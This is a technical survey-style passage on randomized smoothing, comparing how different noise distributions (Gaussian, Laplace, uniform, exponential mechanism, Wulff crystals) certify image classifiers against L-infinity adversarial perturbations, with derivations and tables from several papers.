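The exponential mechanism has the L-infinity norm itself in its exponent, while the Gaussian has a squared norm. Squaring the L-infinity norm would make the mechanism more like the Gaussian but would hardly change the certified radius. In high dimensions, nearly all of the noise lies close to the surface of one cube, and the radius depends on how fast the density falls there. At a given sigma, the squared and unsquared versions have the same typical cube, and their densities fall at almost the same rate near its surface. Yang and colleagues observe more generally that distributions concentrated around the same level set have similar certified radii, even if their densities differ elsewhere.

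### Why a better proof would not help

The bound derived above is tight, at least for a probability-only certificate. The worst base classifier for the exponential mechanism uses the midrange of the noise vector, the point halfway between its largest and smallest coordinates, whereas the worst one for the Gaussian uses the sum of the image's coordinates.

A direct calculation from the density shows that the midrange of this noise follows a one-dimensional Laplace distribution with scale λ in every dimension d. The chance that it exceeds a value t ≥ 0 is therefore exp(−t/λ)/2. A base classifier that returns the correct class exactly when the midrange is below λ × log(1/(2(1 − rho))) is thus correct with probability rho. An attacker who adds r to every coordinate moves the midrange by r, so the probability of the correct class drops to one half when r reaches that threshold, which is the certified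 radius. No larger radius can therefore hold for every base classifier with that rho.

This classifier also explains why cubic noise is weak. In the reference setting, the average of all 3,072 noise coordinates has a standard deviation of 0.009 under both Gaussian noise and the exponential mechanism. Under the exponential mechanism, the midrange has a standard deviation of only 0.0004. The edges of the cube are so sharp that the two extreme coordinates locate its centre more than 20 times as precisely as the average does. This makes an equal shift of every coordinate easier to detect than under Gaussian noise, where no statistic detects such a shift better than the average.

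Trained networks probably do not classify photographs by the two most extreme values among thousands, so the true radii of classifiers smoothed with this noise may be much closer to the Gaussian's than their certified radii are.

### How much noise a guarantee requires

Zheng and colleagues wanted to know whether any other noise could do much better than both, so they needed a measure that applied to every distribution. Because noise reduces accuracy, they asked how much noise each distribution requires for a given level of robustness, and measured the noise by its expected largest coordinate.

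They define robustness with the Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how much two distributions differ. For densities p and q and an order α above 1, it is

D_α(p‖q) = log( E[(p/q)^α] ) / (α − 1),

where E is the average over draws from q. Higher orders put more weight on places where p is much larger than q. Let p be the density of the noise around the original image and q the density around an attacked one. The noise is robust at level ε for radius r if D_α/α never exceeds ε, for any order, any attack of radius r and with p and q in either role. A small ε means that the two noise clouds are hard to tell apart. The division by α suits the Gaussian, for which D_α/α equals ‖δ‖₂²/(2 sigma²) at every order, where δ is the attack.

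Running a network on the noisy images cannot increase the divergence, so the divergence between the class probabilities before and after an attack is also at most ε. A further theorem turns this bound into an ordinary certificate by giving the smallest ε at which the two leading classes could change places. If their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, for example, the predicted class cannot change while ε is below about 1.82.

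For the exponential mechanism, the density ratio is at most exp(r/λ), and a known lemma then gives ε = r²/(2λ²). This is the Gaussian's L2 formula with λ in place of sigma, so by this account the two noises again look like exact counterparts. They separate once ε and r are fixed and the noise is measured. The table leaves out constant factors:

| | Expected largest coordinate | Gap to the lower bound | Gap on CIFAR-10 | Gap on ImageNet |
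|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for any noise | r√d/√ε | none | none | none |
| Gaussian | r√(d log d)/√ε | √(log d) | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Exponential mechanism | rd/√ε | √d | 55 | 388 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that Gaussian noise is an appropriate choice for L-infinity and that the exponential mechanism is not. The Gaussian result surprised them.

Their lower bound comes from differential privacy. They consider images in which every coordinate is either 0 or r/2. An attack can turn any of these images into any other, so robust noise must make them all hard to distinguish, which amounts to a privacy guarantee. An existing theorem limits how accurately a private method can publish the averages of d yes-or-no attributes. They treat one image as a database with one person in it, so the theorem also limits how small the noise can be.

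However, the proof does not establish the factor √d. To apply the theorem, it first clips every noisy coordinate to the range from 0 to r/2. After clipping, no coordinate can be off by more than r/2, however strong the original noise was, so the error of the clipped version cannot grow with d.

The rate is right, and another argument shows it for sigma. Suppose the attacker picks a random pattern of plus and minus signs and changes each coordinate by r in that pattern. If each coordinate is multiplied by its sign and the results are added, the attack shifts the sum by rd. For small ε, robustness requires this shift to be at most about √(2ε) standard deviations of the sum. Averaged over all patterns, the variance of the sum is at most d × sigma², whatever the noise distribution. Sigma must therefore be at least about r√d/√(2ε).

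The Gaussian needs exactly this sigma. Its √(log d) gap arises only because Zheng and colleagues measure noise by its largest coordinate, which favors the exponential mechanism. On CIFAR-10, the largest coordinate of a Gaussian noise vector is typically 3.7 times sigma, compared with 1.7 times for the exponential mechanism. Even when both noises are scaled to have the same expected largest coordinate, the Gaussian's certified radius at rho = 0.99 is about nine times larger.

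### The objection to this notion of robustness

Yang and colleagues, who cite the work under an earlier title, object that its notion of certified robustness is non-standard and "does not imply anything for the original problem". They consider the lower bound only indirect evidence that L-infinity robustness is hard to certify.

The objection is right about the lower bound, because Rényi robustness is sufficient for a certificate but not necessary. Uniform noise on a cube, for example, has a valid certificate against L-infinity attacks but no Rényi robustness, however strong the noise is. Even a slight shift of the cube leaves some points with positive density under one distribution and zero under the other, which makes the Rényi divergence infinite. A lower bound on the noise needed for Rényi robustness therefore cannot rule out a distribution that certifies large radii by other means. Ruling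 that out requires theorems about the standard notion of robustness, and Yang and colleagues and two other groups proved such theorems in the same year.

The outcome of this dispute does not affect the comparison between the Gaussian and the exponential mechanism, because both have exact certificates in the standard sense and the factor of 19 comes from those certificates.

### The experiments

The exponential mechanism is easy to sample from despite its unusual density. One draws a half-width R from a gamma distribution with shape d + 1 and scale λ, then draws each coordinate uniformly between −R and R. Zheng and colleagues compared this noise with Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, using a 110-layer residual network, and on ImageNet, using a 50-layer one. For the L-infinity comparison, they used Salman and colleagues' adversarial training method. They certified 500 test images from each data set,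 with 1,000 noisy copies per image on CIFAR-10 and 10,000 on ImageNet, far fewer than the usual 100,000.

They report the L-infinity radii at which each noise certified roughly 40 to 60% of the images:

| | Gaussian | Exponential mechanism | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.006 (1.5/255) | 0.00015 (0.04/255) | 40 |
| ImageNet | 0.0011 (0.28/255) | 0.000007 (0.002/255) | 157 |

These ratios are about as large as the formulas predict. At equal sigma and rho, the Rényi certificates favor the Gaussian by a factor of 32 on CIFAR-10 and 224 on ImageNet, for any rho up to 0.99.

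The results give weaker support for the predicted scaling of the radii with d, which Zheng and colleagues also take them to confirm. From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, d grows by a factor of 49, so the exponential mechanism's radius should fall by a factor of 49 and the Gaussian's by a factor of 7 to 9. The measured radii fell by factors of 21 and 5.5, respectively. The experiments on the two data sets also differ in the network, the number of classes and the number of noisy copies, so comparing them can show only that the exponential mechanism's radius falls much faster than the Gaussian's.

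The certificates put the exponential mechanism at a disadvantage, because the Rényi method understates its radius more than it understates the Gaussian's. At rho = 0.99, the Rényi method certifies a Gaussian L2 radius of 1.91 sigma, while the exact formula of Cohen and colleagues gives 2.33 sigma. In the paper's own results, this lowers the Gaussian's certified accuracy modestly. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Gaussian noise certified 42.4% of images with the Rényi method and 47.0% with the exact formula, with a suitable noise level for each. For the exponential mechanism, the Rényi method certifies 1.91λ at the same rho, less than half of the exact 3.91λ. Better certificates would therefore have roughly doubled its radius for images at about this rho, to about 0.08/255 on CIFAR-10.

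### Whether the networks favoured the Gaussian

Salman and colleagues' training method uses Gaussian noise. Zheng and colleagues do not mention retraining the networks on noise from the exponential mechanism. If they used the same networks for both kinds of noise, they tested the exponential mechanism on networks that were not trained on its noise.

Such a mismatch probably lowered rho. Yang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on several kinds of noise at sigma = 0.5 and tested each network on the other kinds too. For each kind, the network trained on it classified best. Retraining might even have given the exponential mechanism a higher rho than the Gaussian, because its noise is almost uniform, and they found that convolutional networks reached higher accuracy with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise at equal sigma.

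No training could close the gap at equal sigma, though. Even if a network classified all 100,000 noisy copies of an image correctly under the exponential mechanism at sigma = 0.5, the exact certificate would give a radius of 0.64/255 on CIFAR-10. Under Gaussian noise of the same sigma, a network needs a rho of only 0.61 to certify that radius.

In a wider comparison on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues found that noises with spherical level sets, the Gaussian's shape, certified more images against L-infinity attacks than noises with cubic level sets. They trained separate networks for each distribution and certified them with stronger methods than the Rényi one. For the cubic noises, they extended the search for the best noise level up to sigma = 3.5 to test whether networks could tolerate much more of this noise.

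## Noise drawn independently for each pixel: uniform, Laplace and generalized Gaussian

The simplest way to build noise is to draw each coordinate independently from the same one-dimensional distribution. Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise all work this way, whereas the coordinates of the exponential mechanism share one random half-width. Kumar and colleagues proved that if the noise is independent and its one-dimensional distribution is continuous and symmetric around zero, the L-infinity radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d.

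They paid special attention to the generalized Gaussian family, in which each coordinate has a density proportional to

exp(−|x/b|^q),

where b sets the width and q ≥ 1 the shape. Laplace noise has q = 1 and Gaussian noise has q = 2. As q grows, the top of the curve flattens and its sides steepen, until the noise is uniform between −b and b. The level sets are balls of the Lq norm, the q-th root of the sum of the q-th powers of the absolute entries. Raising q therefore turns the spheres of the Gaussian gradually into cubes, and one might hope that some q above 2 would suit L-infinity attacks better than the Gaussian does.

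### A classifier that only adds up the pixels

To limit the radius for other independent noises, Kumar and colleagues use the classifier that judges an image by the sum of its coordinates, the same one that shows the division by √d to be tight for Gaussian noise. The sum of d independent draws has standard deviation sigma√d, whatever distribution they come from. For the classifier to be correct with probability rho, its threshold must lie some number k of these standard deviations above the average sum. An attacker who adds r to every coordinate moves the sum by rd, and because the noise is symmetric, the correct class loses its majority once rd exceeds k × sigma√d. The certified radius therefore cannot exceed

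r = k × sigma/√d.

The attack moves the sum in proportion to d, while the noise in the sum grows only as √d, so larger images get smaller radii at a fixed sigma and rho. The noise distribution can affect the limit only through k, the threshold measured in standard deviations.

For a general answer, Kumar and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality, which says that a random quantity lands k or more standard deviations from its mean with probability at most 1/k². By symmetry, at most half of that probability lies above the threshold. The classifier errs with probability 1 − rho, so 1 − rho is at most 1/(2k²), and

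k ≤ 1/√(2(1 − rho)).

This needs nothing beyond a finite variance, but it becomes very loose as rho approaches 1. For the generalized Gaussian family, a Chernoff bound does better there. In place of the variance, it uses the average of exp(t × sum) for a positive number t. Because the coordinates are independent, this average is a product of d identical factors, one per coordinate, and Kumar and colleagues show that each factor is at most 1/(1 − (1.85 × t × sigma)²). Choosing t well then gives

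k ≤ 4√(log(1/(1 − rho))).

The table compares both limits with the Gaussian's own k, which is Φ⁻¹(rho).

| rho | Gaussian | Chebyshev limit, any independent noise | Chernoff limit, generalized Gaussians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 2.24 | 6.07 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 7.07 | 8.58 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 22.4 | 10.5 |
| 0.99993 | 3.81 | 84.5 | 12.4 |

The Chernoff limit is tighter than the Chebyshev limit above a rho of about 0.994. Both theorems establish how the radius scales with d, but they don't rule out a better constant. At rho = 0.99, the Chebyshev limit would allow another noise distribution to certify three times the Gaussian's radius. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a constant factor could be critical in some applications, but say they are interested in the dimension.

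### What the central limit theorem adds

The room for a better constant comes mostly from the inequalities. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent draws is close to Gaussian whatever their individual distribution, so k is close to Φ⁻¹(rho) for every ordinary noise. For Laplace noise on CIFAR-10 at rho = 0.99, k differs from the Gaussian value by about 0.01%, and for uniform noise by even less. In the reference setting, the classifier that adds up pixels therefore limits both Laplace and uniform noise to an L-infinity radius of 0.0210, the same as for Gaussian noise.

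The approximation fails for noise so uneven that 3,072 draws don't average out, such as noise that is almost zero on nearly every pixel and enormous on one in several thousand. Chebyshev's inequality still applies there. Such noise would certify very little anyway, because a base classifier could detect a tiny shift from the many pixels that the noise barely changes.

So independent noise can at best match the Gaussian, and it does worse if some base classifier detects the attack more easily than the one that adds up pixels. Such classifiers exist for both Laplace and uniform noise.

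### Laplace noise

If an attacker adds a small r to a coordinate with Laplace noise of scale λ, the density of every noise value above r is multiplied by exp(r/λ), and the density of every value below zero is divided by the same factor. A noise value of 2 is therefore no stronger evidence of an attack than a value of 0.02. Only the sign matters, so the most sensitive base classifier counts the pixels that the noise has raised and those it has lowered.

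Without an attack, the number of raised pixels minus the number of lowered ones has a standard deviation of √d. The attack increases its average by about dr/λ. The majority changes when this increase reaches Φ⁻¹(rho) standard deviations, which gives

r ≈ λ × Φ⁻¹(rho)/√d.

Yang and colleagues derive this formula as a certificate for large d. Since λ is sigma/√2 for Laplace noise, the certified radius is the Gaussian radius divided by √2 at every rho. In the reference setting it is 0.0148, or 3.8/255, compared with 5.4/255 for the Gaussian. A sharper proof could raise it only slightly, because the classifier that counts signs loses its majority at about 0.0152.

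A network under Laplace noise needs a rho of 0.9995 to certify the radius that Gaussian noise of the same strength certifies at rho = 0.99. With Laplace noise at sigma = 0.5, the certified radius is at most 6.2/255, even if the network classifies all 100,000 noisy copies correctly. It therefore cannot certify any CIFAR-10 image at 8/255, while Gaussian noise of the same strength barely can.

### The uniform cube

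Uniform noise between −λ and λ on every coordinate fills a cube with sides of length 2λ. When an attacker adds r to every coordinate, the cube moves toward one of its corners. Along each axis, the old and new cubes share a fraction 1 − r/(2λ) of their width, so the share of their volume that overlaps is

(1 − r/(2λ))^d.

With thousands of coordinates, this power falls very fast. In the reference setting, where λ is 0.87, shifting the cube by one brightness step in every coordinate leaves an overlap of less than 0.1%.

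*Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) introduced the method for turning this overlap into a certificate. It divides the space into four regions: the part only in the old cube, the part only in the new one, the overlap, and everything outside both. Within each region the two densities are constant, so only the share of each region that goes to the correct class matters. In the worst case, the base classifier makes all its errors in the overlap and is wrong everywhere in the part that only the new cube covers. After the attack, the correct class keeps the overlap minus 1 − rho, and this must exceed one half. Solving for r gives

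r = 2λ × (1 − (3/2 − rho)^(1/d)),

which for large d is close to (2λ/d) × log(1/(3/2 − rho)). The radius shrinks as 1/d, as Kumar and colleagues also show in a separate theorem for the cube. At rho = 0.99 in the reference setting it is 0.00038, or 0.1/255, which is 55 times smaller than the Gaussian's. To certify 2/255 at this rho, uniform noise would need a sigma of about 10.

A better network would not increase the radius much. As rho approaches 1, the logarithm approaches log 2, so even a base classifier that makes no errors gets a radius only 3% larger than at rho = 0.99. The exponential mechanism's noise looks almost the same, but its radius has no such limit because its cubes vary slightly in size, which blurs the edge a little. At rho = 0.99 its radius is about three times as large.

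Uniform noise never raises a pixel more than λ above its original value, so a single pixel beyond that limit proves that the image was perturbed. At the certified radius of 0.00038, an average of only 0.67 of the 3,072 pixels exceed the limit. Gaussian and Laplace noise have no such limit, so no single pixel can prove a perturbation, and the classifier has to combine weak evidence from thousands of pixels.

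As with the exponential mechanism, the worst base classifier is unlike a trained network, since it would have to change its answer when one pixel is a fraction of a brightness step too bright. The central limit theorem implies that a network whose decision depends on a sum of the pixels has nearly the same true radius under uniform, Laplace and Gaussian noise of equal sigma.

### Fisher information

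The Fisher information, a quantity from statistics, gives a common way to compare these cases. If f is the density of the noise on one coordinate and f′ is its slope, the Fisher information is the average of (f′/f)². It is high when the density is steep relative to its height, which makes a small shift easy to detect.

For independent noise, the logarithm of the density ratio that defines the worst base classifier is a sum of d terms, one per coordinate. When r is small and d is large, the central limit theorem applies to this sum too, so the classifier behaves as though the noise were Gaussian, with a strength set by the Fisher information I. The certified radius is then approximately

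Φ⁻¹(rho)/√(d × I).

For Gaussian noise, I = 1/sigma², which gives the familiar formula. For Laplace noise, f′/f is always 1/λ or −1/λ, so I = 1/λ² = 2/sigma², and the radius is smaller by a factor of √2. For uniform noise, the density jumps to zero, so I is infinite and the formula gives a radius of zero. This indicates that the true radius shrinks faster than 1/√d, which the direct calculation for the cube confirms.

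The Cramér-Rao inequality, which limits how precisely data can estimate an unknown quantity, implies that I is at least 1/sigma² for every noise distribution, and only the Gaussian reaches this minimum. At equal sigma and rho, Gaussian noise therefore gives the largest certified L-infinity radius of any independent noise once d is large enough for the approximation to hold.

The same optimum appears in differential privacy, where an opponent tries to tell which of two databases produced a noisy statistic, much as the worst base classifier separates an attacked image from the original. *Ensuring Privacy with Constrained Additive Noise by Minimizing Fisher Information* (2018) reports that Gaussian noise has the least Fisher information for a given expected squared error. In *A Central Limit Theorem for Differentially Private Query Answering*, Dong, Su and Zhang (2021) proved that a wide class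 of noises, including every generalized Gaussian with finite q, gives almost exactly the same protection as Gaussian noise in high dimensions when scaled by its Fisher information. In their numerical examples, the agreement was already close in 30 dimensions.

Dong and colleagues' theorem excludes a small share of directions, such as a change to a single coordinate, where there is no averaging across coordinates. It does not exclude the corner direction for independent noise, because every coordinate contributes equally. The theorem also requires finite Fisher information, so it does not cover uniform noise on a cube. Dong and colleagues leave a version for bounded noise to future work.

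The formulas of Dong and colleagues for the variance and Fisher information of generalized Gaussians also give the approximate radius for any q. In the reference setting:

| Exponent q | L-infinity radius | Share of the Gaussian's radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Laplace) | 3.8/255 | 71% |
| 1.5 | 5.1/255 | 96% |
| 2 (Gaussian) | 5.4/255 | 100% |
| 3 | 5.0/255 | 94% |
| 4 | 4.6/255 | 85% |
| 8 | 3.4/255 | 63% |
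| 16 | 2.4/255 | 44% |
| Uniform, exact formula | 0.1/255 | 2% |

The certified radius falls steadily as the level sets become more like cubes, but small departures from the Gaussian reduce it only a little. At q = 3, a slightly higher rho would offset the reduction.

The choice of noise matters in a different way when there is only one coordinate, where the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms are the same. These are the certified L-infinity radii at sigma = 0.5 and rho = 0.99:

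| Noise | One coordinate | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.16 | 0.0210 | 0.0030 |
| Laplace | 1.38 | 0.0148 | 0.0021 |
| Uniform | 0.85 | 0.00038 | 0.0000077 |

With one coordinate, Laplace noise certifies more than the Gaussian at this rho because its density ratio never exceeds exp(r/λ), even far out in the tail. With thousands of coordinates, as in an image, the log density ratio summed over coordinates follows a bell curve under both noises, and this benefit disappears. Only the Fisher information then matters, and Laplace noise is worse than the Gaussian on that measure.

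### Certificates for other exponents

*Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees* (Hayes, 2020) derives certificates for generalized Gaussian noise. Hayes measures the difference between the original and shifted noise by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of their density ratio. For every whole number p, noise with exponent q = p then gives a guarantee against attacks with a limited Lp norm.

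This method is simple but underestimates the radius. For Gaussian noise at rho = 0.99, it certifies an L2 radius of 1.80 sigma, while the exact formula gives 2.33 sigma. For the corner direction in the reference setting, it gives an L-infinity radius of 0.0138 for noise with q = 4 and 0.0162 for the Gaussian. The Gaussian radius is 17% larger, which matches the difference found from the Fisher information, because the Kullback-Leibler divergence is proportional to the Fisher information for small shifts.

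Hayes also trained networks on this noise and certified 400 test images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The radii were useful for small p but vanished as p increased, and Hayes concludes that randomized smoothing suffers from a curse of dimensionality. These results don't isolate the effect of the noise's shape, because the attack norm and the noise level both change with q. Hayes keeps the scale parameter b at 0.25, so sigma falls from 0.35 for Laplace noise to 0.18 for the Gaussian and about 0.15 for q = 3, and this weaker noise causes some of the decline in radii.

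### The CIFAR-10 experiments at three resolutions

Kumar and colleagues tested their bounds on CIFAR-10 at 32 × 32, 16 × 16 and 8 × 8 pixels. For each resolution, exponent and noise level, they trained a separate 110-layer residual network on the same noise they later used for certification. They shrank the images before adding the noise, then repeated pixel values to bring them back to 32 × 32, so every network had the same number of parameters. They certified 500 test images and reported the median certified radius.

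The noise levels (sigma) were 0.12, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. At 1.0, the networks failed to certify the median image at any resolution. At 0.5 they certified it only at full resolution, and at 0.25 they failed to certify it at 8 × 8.

For attacks with a limited Lp norm, with p above 2, they compared noise of exponent q = p with ordinary Gaussian noise. For the Gaussian, they plotted radii certified by the method of Cohen and colleagues, but for the other noises they plotted upper bounds from their own theorems, using the rho they had measured. The radii for the other noises were not certified, and the true values could be far lower than these bounds.

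The upper bounds exceeded the Gaussian certificates by at most a constant factor, so Kumar and colleagues conclude that the other noise distributions can improve on Gaussian noise by no more than a constant factor. The Chebyshev bound was tighter than the Chernoff bound in every setting except sigma = 0.12 at full resolution, where rho was high enough to make the Chernoff bound tighter.

These plots could not have shown the Gaussian ahead, even if it was better. At equal rho, the Chebyshev bound is at least 1.7 times the Gaussian's certified radius, and the Chernoff bound is at least 2.8 times as large. Rho hardly varied with the shape of the noise in these experiments, so the other distributions' curves had to lie above the Gaussian's. The experiment does rule out a distribution that gains enough in rho to overcome the division by √d. A direct comparison requires the other distributions'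 actual radii, and for L-infinity, the radii from the Fisher information are smaller than the Gaussian's at every q.

A second experiment used only Gaussian noise and measured how image resolution affects certified radii in practice. From 8 × 8 to 32 × 32 pixels, √d grows fourfold, so an L-infinity radius shrinks to a quarter if rho stays the same. But rho rose with resolution, as Cohen and colleagues' argument about averaging neighbouring pixels suggests. At sigma = 0.12, it rose enough to outweigh the larger d, so the higher-resolution images had larger certified radii for norms above L2.

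Kumar and colleagues call this scenario artificial because the task was the same at every resolution, whereas people usually collect high-resolution images for tasks that are too hard at low resolution. When they compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet at sigma = 0.25, rho did not rise substantially, and the radii for norms above L2 fell almost as fast as the formula predicts at constant rho. For L-infinity, the formula predicts a sevenfold drop. They conclude that no new choice of independent noise can prevent this decline, and suggest developing noise that depends on the input.

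## The shape that theory calls best for L-infinity: Wulff crystals

Noise with independent coordinates cannot do better than Gaussian noise against L-infinity attacks in high dimensions, and noise with cubic level sets does far worse. That leaves noise with dependent coordinates and level sets of some other shape. Yang and colleagues worked out which shape is best against a given set of attacks. For L-infinity, the best shape behaves almost exactly like a sphere when there are thousands of coordinates, though it is neither a sphere nor a cube.

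### Shadows

Their argument starts with uniform noise on a solid body S of volume 1, where the noise vector is equally likely to land anywhere inside S. An attack v shifts the body. As with the uniform cube, the worst base classifier makes its errors where the old and new bodies overlap, and is also wrong everywhere outside the old body. If it errs with probability p before the attack, then afterwards it errs with probability

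p + (volume of the new body that lies outside the old one).

For a convex body and a small shift, this extra volume is a thin layer. Its size is the length of v times the area of the shadow that S casts when light shines along v. (With d coordinates, the shadow has d − 1 dimensions, and "area" means its volume in those dimensions.)

An L-infinity attack of radius r in the corner direction has length r√d. A body's growth rate, the error probability gained per unit of r, is therefore √d times the area of its shadow in that direction. An image with rho slightly above one half has a certified radius of about (rho − 1/2) divided by the growth rate. The best body has the lowest growth rate under its worst attack.

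A cube of volume 1 casts a shadow of area 1 along each axis and √d along the corner direction. In three dimensions, the corner shadow is a regular hexagon of area 1.73. On CIFAR-10, the corner shadow has area 55.4, and multiplying by the length of the attack, also 55.4, gives a growth rate of 3,072. A ball of volume 1 casts the same shadow in every direction, and in high dimensions the shadow's area is close to √e, or 1.65, so the ball's growth rate on CIFAR-10 is about 91.

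For barely correct images, uniform noise on the ball therefore certifies 34 times the radius that uniform noise on a cube of equal volume does. At equal sigma the factor is 40, because the ball has a smaller sigma than the cube when both have volume 1 (0.24 versus 0.29).

### From shadows to crystals

To find the best body, we can split the growth rate into contributions from each patch of its surface. When the body moves in direction v, each forward-facing patch sweeps out volume in proportion to its area and to how directly it faces v. If n is the patch's outward unit normal, the contribution per unit of area is n·v when this is positive and zero otherwise.

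Yang and colleagues average this contribution over all the corners y of the attack ball. Every corner has an opposite corner, so the average is half of E|n·y|. The average growth rate is then the body's surface area with each patch weighted by this average, which depends only on the direction the patch faces.

The same problem arises with crystals. A soap bubble is round because its surface tension is equal in all directions. A crystal's surface energy depends on which way the surface faces, and the shape with the least energy for its volume usually has flat faces. The Russian physicist George Wulff proposed this shape in 1901, but mathematicians only proved much later that it is optimal in general.

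The Wulff crystal for a given attack ball is the body that extends a distance of

E|x·y|

from its centre in the direction of each unit vector x, where y is a random corner of the attack ball. More precisely, this is the distance from the centre to the plane that is perpendicular to x and just touches the body. For the L2 ball, which has no corners, y is a random point on the surface. Only the shape of the crystal matters, since noise of any width can use it.

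No body of the same volume has a lower growth rate at its worst corner of the L1 or L-infinity ball than the Wulff crystal. Among bodies of equal volume, the crystal has the lowest growth rate averaged over all corners. By symmetry, its growth rate is the same at every corner, so its worst rate equals its average. Any other body's worst rate is at least its own average, which is at least the crystal's.

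### A cube for L1, a ball for L2, a zonotope for L-infinity

The best body has the same shape as the attack ball only for L2, where the crystal is a ball.

The corners of the L1 ball are the unit vectors along the axes and their negatives, so E|x·y| is the L1 norm of x divided by d. The body that extends this far in each direction x is a cube, which makes the cube the right shape for L1 attacks rather than L-infinity attacks.

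The L-infinity ball has 2^d corners, one for each vector of plus and minus signs. Its Wulff crystal is the set of points reachable from the centre by moving along each of these vectors in turn, forwards or backwards, by any amount up to a fixed limit. Mathematicians call a shape built this way a zonotope.

In two dimensions there are only two diagonals to move along, and the crystal is a square standing on one corner. In three dimensions there are four, and the crystal is a rhombic dodecahedron, which has twelve identical diamond-shaped faces. On CIFAR-10 the number of diagonals is 2 to the power 3,071, which has 925 digits. Yang and colleagues know of no simpler description of the crystal in higher dimensions. They call it hard to sample from and connect it to many open problems in polytope theory.

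### Why the crystal is nearly a ball

The distance E|x·y| is the average absolute value of the sum of the entries of x after each entry receives a random sign. Khintchine's inequality, a standard result about such sums, bounds it on both sides:

‖x‖₂/√2 ≤ E|x·y| ≤ ‖x‖₂.

The upper bound holds with equality when x has a single nonzero entry, since the sum is then always plus or minus that entry. The lower bound holds with equality at x = (1, 1, 0, …, 0), where the sum is zero half the time and plus or minus 2 otherwise, so its average absolute value is 1, while the length of x is √2. The crystal therefore fits between spheres of radius 0.71 and 1. Yang and colleagues obtain the same two radii from the crystal's nearest faces and farthest vertices.

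Both extremes occur in directions that involve only one or two pixels. If x has thousands of entries of similar size, the sum is nearly Gaussian by the central limit theorem, and its average absolute value is √(2/π), or 0.80, times the length of x. The crystal therefore extends about equally far in nearly all directions.

Khintchine's inequality also limits how much any body can improve on the ball, because it implies that E|n·y| is at least 0.71 for every patch of surface. For the ball, E|n·y| averages 0.80, and the ball has the smallest surface area of any body with the same volume. On CIFAR-10, any body's growth rate is therefore at least 0.71/0.80, or 89%, of the ball's. For barely correct images, its certified radius is at most 13% larger than the ball's.

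The actual improvement is probably far smaller. When the crystal is scaled to volume 1, its growth rate is d/2 times the d-th root of its original volume. Yang and colleagues estimate that volume from the determinants of random matrices with entries of plus and minus 1, and find that the growth rate approaches the ball's as d increases. They call this calculation heuristic, though they checked its approximations numerically for moderately large d. Because of the d-th root, even a tenfold error in the volume would change the growth rate on CIFAR-10 by less than 0.1%.

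The table compares growth rates against L-infinity attacks for bodies of volume 1. The cross-polytope is the shape of the L1 ball. The last two figures for the crystal rely on the heuristic estimate.

| Body | 2 dimensions | 3 dimensions | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Cross-polytope | 1.41 | 2.48 | 120 | 841 |
| Ball | 1.60 | 2.09 | 91 | 640 |
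| Wulff crystal | 1.41 | 1.89 | 91 | 640 |

In two dimensions the crystal and the cross-polytope are the same shape, and their certified radius for barely correct images is 13% larger than the ball's. The crystal's advantage over the ball is 11% in three dimensions and almost disappears on images.

The cross-polytope stays within a constant factor of the ball. At equal sigma this factor is √2, the same as between Laplace and Gaussian noise. Only the cube gets steadily worse relative to the ball as images grow.

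### Turning growth rates into certified radii

For uniform noise the growth rate hardly depends on the error probability, but for most noises it does. Yang and colleagues therefore define g(p) as the fastest rate at which any attack can increase the error probability of any base classifier that currently errs with probability p. Their differential method then certifies the radius

∫ dp/g(p), taken from p = 1 − rho to p = 1/2.

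This is like calculating a travel time. The error probability starts at 1 − rho and must reach one half before the answer can change, and g(p) is the fastest it can rise when it equals p.

g(p) is the maximum growth rate over all directions of attack. The growth rate for a direction depends on how fast the logarithm of the noise density falls in that direction at each noise vector. The worst classifier puts its errors on the share p of noise vectors where the log density falls fastest, and the growth rate is the sum of the rates of fall over those vectors, weighted by their probability.

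The exponential mechanism is an easy example. Its density is proportional to exp(−‖z‖∞/λ), so only the largest coordinate matters. When an attack changes every coordinate, the log density falls at rate 1/λ for half of the noise vectors and rises at the same rate for the other half. The worst classifier uses vectors where the log density falls, so g(p) = p/λ. The integral then gives the same L-infinity radius as the direct proof. For Gaussian noise, the method also gives the exact L2 radius of Cohen and colleagues.

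Against an L1 attack that changes a single pixel, the same noise behaves very differently. That pixel has the largest noise value in only one of every d noise vectors, so the attack usually leaves the density unchanged. Except at very small p, g(p) is 1/(2dλ), and the certified L1 radius is

2dλ × (rho − 1/2).

The factor d now cancels the d that makes λ so small at a fixed sigma.

The differential method can underestimate the true radius because it lets the worst-case classifier change at every step of the attack, while a real classifier stays fixed. For the uniform cube in the reference setting, it gives an L-infinity radius of 0.00028, compared with the exact 0.00038.

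The loss is tiny for smoother noise in high dimensions. Yang and colleagues checked this with an exact procedure, the level set method, which splits the noise into thin shells of equal density and measures how much of each shell belongs to the worst-case error region. The procedure is practical only for very symmetric shapes such as balls and cubes. The two methods gave indistinguishable radii for noise with density proportional to exp(−‖z‖₂/λ) in 1,024 dimensions.

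### The limits of the optimality theorem

Yang and colleagues extend the result for solid bodies to noise in general. They prove that, among all symmetric densities whose level sets enclose the same volumes, g(1/2) is lowest when the level sets are Wulff crystals. This claim is narrower than saying that crystal noise certifies the largest radius.

The value g(1/2) is a growth rate at a single point, for an infinitesimal shift. It determines the radius only when rho is barely above one half, where the certified radius is close to zero under any noise. In the reference setting with rho lowered to 0.51, the Gaussian's L-infinity radius is 0.06/255.

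At higher rho, the shape of the level sets alone no longer determines which noise certifies the larger radius. Uniform noise on a ball has spherical level sets like the Gaussian, and near rho = 1/2 the two certify the same radius at equal sigma. But at rho = 0.99 in the reference setting, the uniform ball certifies only 3.0/255, while the Gaussian certifies 5.4/255. The uniform ball loses radius because of its sharp edge, as the uniform cube does.

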